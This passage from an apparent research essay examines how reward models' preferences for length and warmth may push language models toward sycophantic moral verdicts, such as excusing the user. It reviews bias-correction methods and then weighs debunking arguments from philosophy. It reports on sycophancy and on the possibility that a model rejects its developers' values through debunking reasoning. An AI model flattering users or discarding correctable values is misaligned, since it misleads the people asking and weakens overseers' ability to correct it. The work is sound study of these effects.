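The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, estimates a direction in the activations from long and short answers to the same prompt, then deletes it. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models on the general prompts, and four of the five then picked better answers. This suggests that developers should measure both length and stance among answers to the same moral question.

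### Would penalising length make advice more lenient?

In the Reddit data, answers that endorsed the poster were shorter than critical ones. If the same gap holds among a single model's answers to each post, penalising length should make the model endorse posters more often. The experiments above didn't test this prediction.

The normal-distribution model also gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. The gap in length is about 0.28 standard deviations, so if training shortens answers by one standard deviation purely by selecting among answers the policy already gives, the log odds of endorsement rise by 0.28. The share of endorsing answers would then rise from 39% to about 46%.

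The highest penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment shortened answers by only 34 tokens, or about a third of a standard deviation in the Reddit data. The same calculation predicts that this would raise the figure from 39% to about 41%. Reliably detecting a change that small would take about 7,000 independent answers from each policy, so a test should probably use a stronger penalty.

The prediction could fail in several ways:

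- The policy might learn to trim filler while keeping the same criticism, in which case endorsement wouldn't change.
- It might cut the sentence about the friend's feelings from a mostly comforting answer. Under the Reddit labelling rule, endorsement would then appear to jump although the overall message had barely changed.
- Some policies might agree with users at length, as in the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, where training on sycophancy also increased padding. Penalising length could then reduce endorsement.

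A length penalty should change one-word verdicts less than open-ended advice, because the verdicts showed no reliable link with length. If it changed both by the same amount, selection among short and long answers probably wouldn't explain the change. Including posts where readers cleared the poster would help distinguish general leniency from poorer judgment, as in the proposed warmth experiment.

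### Do newer remedies check positions?

Newer methods correct for several styles at once, which should leave fewer known biases that training could reinforce instead. Shinoda and colleagues identify neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. While the model scores an answer, they fix each of these neurons at its median value, so that its activity is the same for every answer. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons.

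Their method avoids the usual trade-off, in which a correction raises accuracy when the better answer is short and lowers it when the better answer is long. In one of their two reward models, though, it did so partly because it changed little. When the better answer was shorter, the correction raised the model's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. When the researchers used the reward model to choose training pairs for a Llama model, the trained model's answers averaged 2,368 characters without the correction, 2,345 with it, and 1,881 with the length penalty.

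Some neurons that track an answer's length may also respond to whether it blames the user. If so, adjusting those neurons to correct for length would also weaken the reward model's response to the verdict. That might remove an unwanted bonus for taking a particular stance, or it might remove a preference that the raters really had.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, choose a different correction for each dataset. Their method learns to recognise seven features inside a reward model: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each feature a, it finds the direction C in the model's activations that varies with that feature, then edits the weights w that turn activations into a score:

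w(new) = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

At λ = 1, the new score no longer varies with the feature in the data used to find C. The method chooses λ separately for each feature and limits how much the edit may reduce accuracy. On a new dataset, it picks the features that matter most to the scores there and applies up to a set number of edits.

This kind of edit could affect moral positions even when it targets only length. Suppose raters don't care about length but think the guest was wrong, and "wrong" answers are longer. Longer answers then score higher because raters agree with their verdict. To remove the link between length and score, the edit has to weaken the preference for "wrong" or penalise length, and both changes favour "not wrong".

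Liu and colleagues checked the answers of trained policies, which many earlier papers on these corrections had not done. They trained two small models with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of one reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 score the answers.

| | Qwen3-4B: before / original reward / edited reward | Llama-3.2-3B: before / original reward / edited reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 10 | 4.24 / 4.29 / 4.53 | 3.85 / 4.02 / 4.01 |
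| Sycophancy score | 0.06 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.11 / 0.03 |
| Average length, words | 274 / 331 / 285 | 301 / 318 / 291 |

The edited reward reduced sycophancy without lowering quality, so correcting several biases together can work better than correcting length alone. But a model could lower its sycophancy score by blaming users more often, by siding less with whoever is asking, or by dropping compliments while keeping every judgment the same, so we can't tell from the score whether or how the models' verdicts changed.

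Few researchers look for side effects of any kind. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on correcting reward models and related training methods, and none reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without shifting or overcorrecting it. Twelve of them found that the resulting policy gave better answers but didn't report what happened to the other biases. The main checks in the experiments described here were:

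| Remedy | What it changes | What researchers checked in the resulting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Subtracts points for each token | Length, knowledge, stated confidence, response to pushback |
| Post-hoc calibration | Subtracts the fitted effect of length | Win rate, mathematics accuracy |
| Deleting a direction | Removes a length signal from the activations | Win rate, mathematics accuracy |
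| Fixing neurons | Holds style-related neurons at their medians | Win rate, length, conversation quality, truthfulness |
| Adaptive edits | Changes the scoring weights for several features | Quality, verbosity, sycophancy, length |

None of these checks measures a moral position. Researchers who have already trained policies on both the original and the corrected reward could add such a measure fairly easily. They could ask both policies about the wedding, once as the guest and once as the friend, and report how often each policy takes each side.

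## Is a verdict that came about this way less trustworthy?

Suppose a developer runs these tests and finds that rewarding warmth made a model more likely to tell the wedding guest "you weren't wrong". A guest who learned this might decide to ignore the verdict, reasoning as follows:

1. The model says "not wrong" because that verdict tended to come in a warm style, which training rewarded.
2. Whether a verdict tends to come in a warm style has no bearing on whether it is right.
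3. If something with no bearing on whether a verdict is right leads a model to give it, the model's giving it is no evidence that it is right.
4. So the model's saying "not wrong" is no evidence that the guest wasn't wrong.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it challenges a belief by pointing to where it came from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that they took a pill designed to cause that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. In the same way, the guest should go back to whatever they thought before asking the model. The argument gives them no reason to conclude that they were wrong.

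The best-known argument of this form is about evolution. As Dale and Saad summarise it, the philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection did much to shape our values. We have no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so, she concluded, our values are very unlikely to track those truths. Her argument applies to all our values, which makes it hard to find any that we could use to check the others. The argument about style applies only to a model's verdicts, which people can check with their own judgment.

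Street prefers to answer this problem with constructivism, the view that moral truths depend on people's own moral attitudes. But constructivism wouldn't make a verdict that came from style trustworthy, because raters who chose the warm answer for its warmth were expressing a taste in writing, not a moral attitude towards missing weddings.

### When an irrelevant influence matters

The third step is too strong as it stands, because almost every belief has some cause that doesn't bear on its truth. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with a harmless case in which he believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports the belief.

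*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses a more troubling case. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between kinds of truth that Harvard philosophers tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Where he studied seemed to explain why he accepted the distinction without being evidence for it.

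According to Vavova, White thinks the only thing that should worry Cohen is that informed people disagree with him. White is also suspicious of any rule that makes us establish our own reliability on independent grounds, since such a rule leads towards doubting everything. Vavova shares this suspicion but disagrees that only disagreement should worry Cohen. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but they would all have reason to doubt their beliefs. She proposes a weaker rule, that we should revise our confidence in a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it.

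Her main example is an experiment in which people watch a video and then read data about pet therapy for elderly patients. Afterwards they learn that, for half of them, the video contained subliminal cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data. A participant can't reply, "Pet therapy does work, so luckily I wasn't in that half", because this assumes the belief in question. But people who know only in general that somebody might have primed them needn't revise anything.

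Similarly, the guest can't say, "I really wasn't wrong, so luckily the training pushed the model the right way." The mere possibility of bias would give them little reason to distrust the model, but a measured shift in its verdicts would give them a good one. The earlier finding that models often clear both sides of the same quarrel is also a reason for doubt, whether or not style is the cause.

### How much of the verdict comes from style?

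In the worked example, the model already answered "not wrong" 50% of the time, and light training raised that to 60%. If training changed no answers in the other direction, it accounts for only one in six of the "not wrong" answers.

The model's verdict should therefore keep some of its value as evidence. To see how much, suppose that before training the model says "not wrong" in 70% of its answers when the guest wasn't wrong, and in 30% when the guest was. Suppose also that "not wrong" answers are warmer by the same amount in both cases. Rewarding warmth multiplies the odds of "not wrong" by the same factor in each case, about 1.5 for the light training in the example (β = 1) and about 5 for the heavier training (β = 0.25). The table assumes that the guest initially sees a 50% chance of having been wrong.

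| | Before training | Odds × 1.5 | Odds × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "not wrong" when the guest wasn't wrong | 70% | 78% | 92% |
| Says "not wrong" when the guest was wrong | 30% | 39% | 68% |
| Chance the guest wasn't wrong, after hearing "not wrong" | 70% | 67% | 57% |
| Chance the guest was wrong, after hearing "wrong" | 70% | 73% | 80% |

Light training barely weakens "not wrong" as evidence that the guest wasn't wrong. Even after heavy training it is still slight evidence, so the debunking argument's conclusion holds only in the limit of ever heavier training. A guest who hears "you were wrong" should probably take it more seriously than before the training, since a model that has learned to excuse people is less likely to blame them without cause.

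The table assumes that the question has a right answer and that the model had some ability to find it before training. If the model had originally answered "not wrong" equally often in both cases, its verdict would have been worthless even without a reward for warmth.

### Can style be a sign of a better verdict?

The second step of the argument fails if style is correlated with something that bears on the verdict. Length plausibly is, because working through both sides of a quarrel takes space. Suppose that the correct verdict, whichever it is, tends to come in longer answers, and that rewarding length multiplies its odds by 1.5. The model in the table would then be right 78% of the time instead of 70%. A preference about style would still have influenced its verdicts, but that would be no reason to trust them less. If the correct verdict tended to come in shorter answers, and rewarding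 length divided its odds by 1.5, the figure would fall to 61%. We can't tell from the Reddit data which case is closer to the truth, because readers had blamed every poster.

Most moral theories would favour attention to the people a decision affects, and warmth might be a sign of that attention. But the warmth in a reply to the guest is mostly attention to the guest. As the earlier evidence showed, replies that endorse the user are less likely to mention the other person, so this warmth may come with less concern for the friend. Warmth toward both of them would be a better sign that the verdict is trustworthy.

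A similar dispute concerns the wording of moral dilemmas. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, asked people whether a man should divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. A reader replied that this might not be a pure bias, since acts that people intend as killings are usually worse than acts they intend as rescues. Warmth is probably, at best, a reasonable guide in general that can still mislead in a particular case.

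*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) warns that even training that rewards the quality of a model's arguments, rather than their style, could select for how they sound. In the training it describes, a model compares pairs of its own moral arguments on several aspects of quality and learns from the results. The model's ratings resembled those of human annotators, but the paper's subtitle describes the resulting models as "decisive but pliable". If a model argues more firmly but changes its mind more easily, its firmness is little evidence that it is right.

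### Debunking arguments about models trained on feedback

Philosophers have made related arguments about AI, though apparently not about style in particular. Schuster and Kilov make one of the more direct criticisms in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. According to a 2025 summary by their research group, MINT, they examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, and conclude that none of these gives a model's outputs enough justification or political legitimacy on moral questions where reasonable people disagree.

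Their objection would apply even if raters judged every answer on its merits, because a majority of raters can be wrong about a disputed question. A style-driven verdict is even less trustworthy, because it doesn't reflect what the raters thought about the question.

Dale and Saad consider what would happen if a model applied debunking arguments to its own values. People helped to select those values, and people often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. On those grounds, the model might reject the values its developers gave it. Dale and Saad think ordinary training on human feedback is unlikely to teach a model to handle such arguments well. They would rather a powerful model changed its values too little in response than too much, provided people could still correct it. So a reason for users to trust a verdict less isn't automatically a reason for the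 model to abandon it.

The main counterargument is that most of a model's moral knowledge doesn't come from preference training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models form moral concepts from large amounts of text without being explicitly taught morality, and that researchers can find these concepts in the models' internal activations. If that knowledge is any good, a reward for style distorts a judgment that already had some basis, as in the table. The review also describes weaknesses, including gaps between a model's stated principles and its concrete judgments, and a tendency to adapt its justifications to who the user seems to be. That tendency matters a lot on a question like the wedding, where the user is an interested party.

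### People's moral judgments shift too

If sensitivity to irrelevant features disqualifies a model, it might disqualify people too. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which they gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and others. One pair of dilemmas involves saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, someone can push a man into its path, much as in the footbridge dilemma, and in the other, someone can switch the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person.

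Schwitzgebel (2011) reports in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* that 54% of philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent when they read about the switch first, and 73% did when they read about the push first. For those with doctorates in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. Non-philosophers' ratings shifted by about the same amount.

The order of the dilemmas also seemed to influence philosophers' principles. After the dilemmas, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read about the switch first, but only 46% if they had read about the push first. This result is less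 secure, because the figures were 59% and 62%, respectively, when Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015).

The later study did find a very large effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this and a similar scenario, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would "die", and 32% when they described how many would "be saved". The researchers told half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Neither this nor expertise in the subject reduced the effects.

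The philosophers may have been responding to something relevant. Another researcher had suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have had the same effect in the second scenario participants read, but answers there moved towards the choice that the first scenario's wording had encouraged. Horvath and Wiegmann later found that moral philosophers were also swayed by whether the options said "die" or "saved". The philosophers seemed to resist the simpler wording change in the shark case, but that advantage would not remain statistically significant after a correction for testing several scenarios.

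These studies are a good answer to anyone who dismisses a model's verdicts for being sensitive to style but trusts an ethicist's without question. They don't make the model's verdicts any more likely to be right. If models and ethicists are both unreliable on some kind of question, we should be more careful with both.

Asking several friends who heard the wedding story in different orders helps because they may err in different directions, but a lean from training pushes all of the model's answers the same way. After the heavy training in the table, 68% of the model's answers excuse a guest who was wrong. If the guest asks nine times, the majority verdict will excuse them about 87% of the time. Asking another company's model would help only if its training had not favoured the same style and verdict.

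Models are at least easier to test than people. In a comment on his 2012 post, Schwitzgebel wished for an endless supply of professional philosophers who didn't know his hypotheses. A researcher can give the same dilemma to a fresh copy of a model thousands of times, changing one feature of the wording at a time.

### What would restore trust?

Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that an irrelevant influence can matter even when it isn't a strong enough reason to give up a belief. For the guest, a small shift in the model's verdicts might simply be a reason to check this verdict before relying on it.

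One way to check is to compare the model's verdicts in warm and cool answers. If the reward depends only on warmth, training should not change the share of answers that excuse the guest at any given level of warmth. So if the model excuses the guest in warm answers and blames the guest in cool ones, the verdict depends on style, and the reward for warmth has made excusing the guest more common. If the verdict is the same in both, selection for warmth probably isn't the explanation.

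A model could pass this test even if it learned its verdict as a proxy for a preferred style, because a learned preference for answering "not wrong" would apply in every style. Asking for a cool tone also changes the question, since a model may treat a request for bluntness as a request for blame.

Developers could do more than users, because they can compare the model's verdicts before and after training. Vavova points out that people can't correct for an influence unless they know how it has affected them. If a developer reported that training had multiplied the odds of a "not wrong" verdict by five on questions like this, the guest would know to treat "not wrong" as weak evidence and "wrong" as fairly strong evidence.

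If raters' style preferences shaped a model's moral verdicts, its agreement with people on a benchmark would be less reassuring. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on such agreement and may miss the moral reasoning that models need in real use. A model could match people's verdicts on familiar dilemmas, and style could still sway its verdict on a new one.

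The guest can also judge the model's reasons instead of relying on its word. Suppose the reasons are that the friend had paid for the guest's place and that the text arrived only the day before. The guest can confirm both facts and decide whether they matter. How those reasons ended up in the answer doesn't affect this check, just as the pill doesn't affect a botanist's map of where baobabs grow.

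But an answer can give only true reasons and still leave out the most important ones. A warm reply might mention the exhausting month at work but omit the friend's costs. Models may also produce reasons to fit a verdict they would have given anyway, which is how Schwitzgebel interprets the philosophers' changing support for double effect. It would help to ask the model for the best case against its verdict and compare the two cases. It would help more to ask the friend, since the model has only the guest's account.
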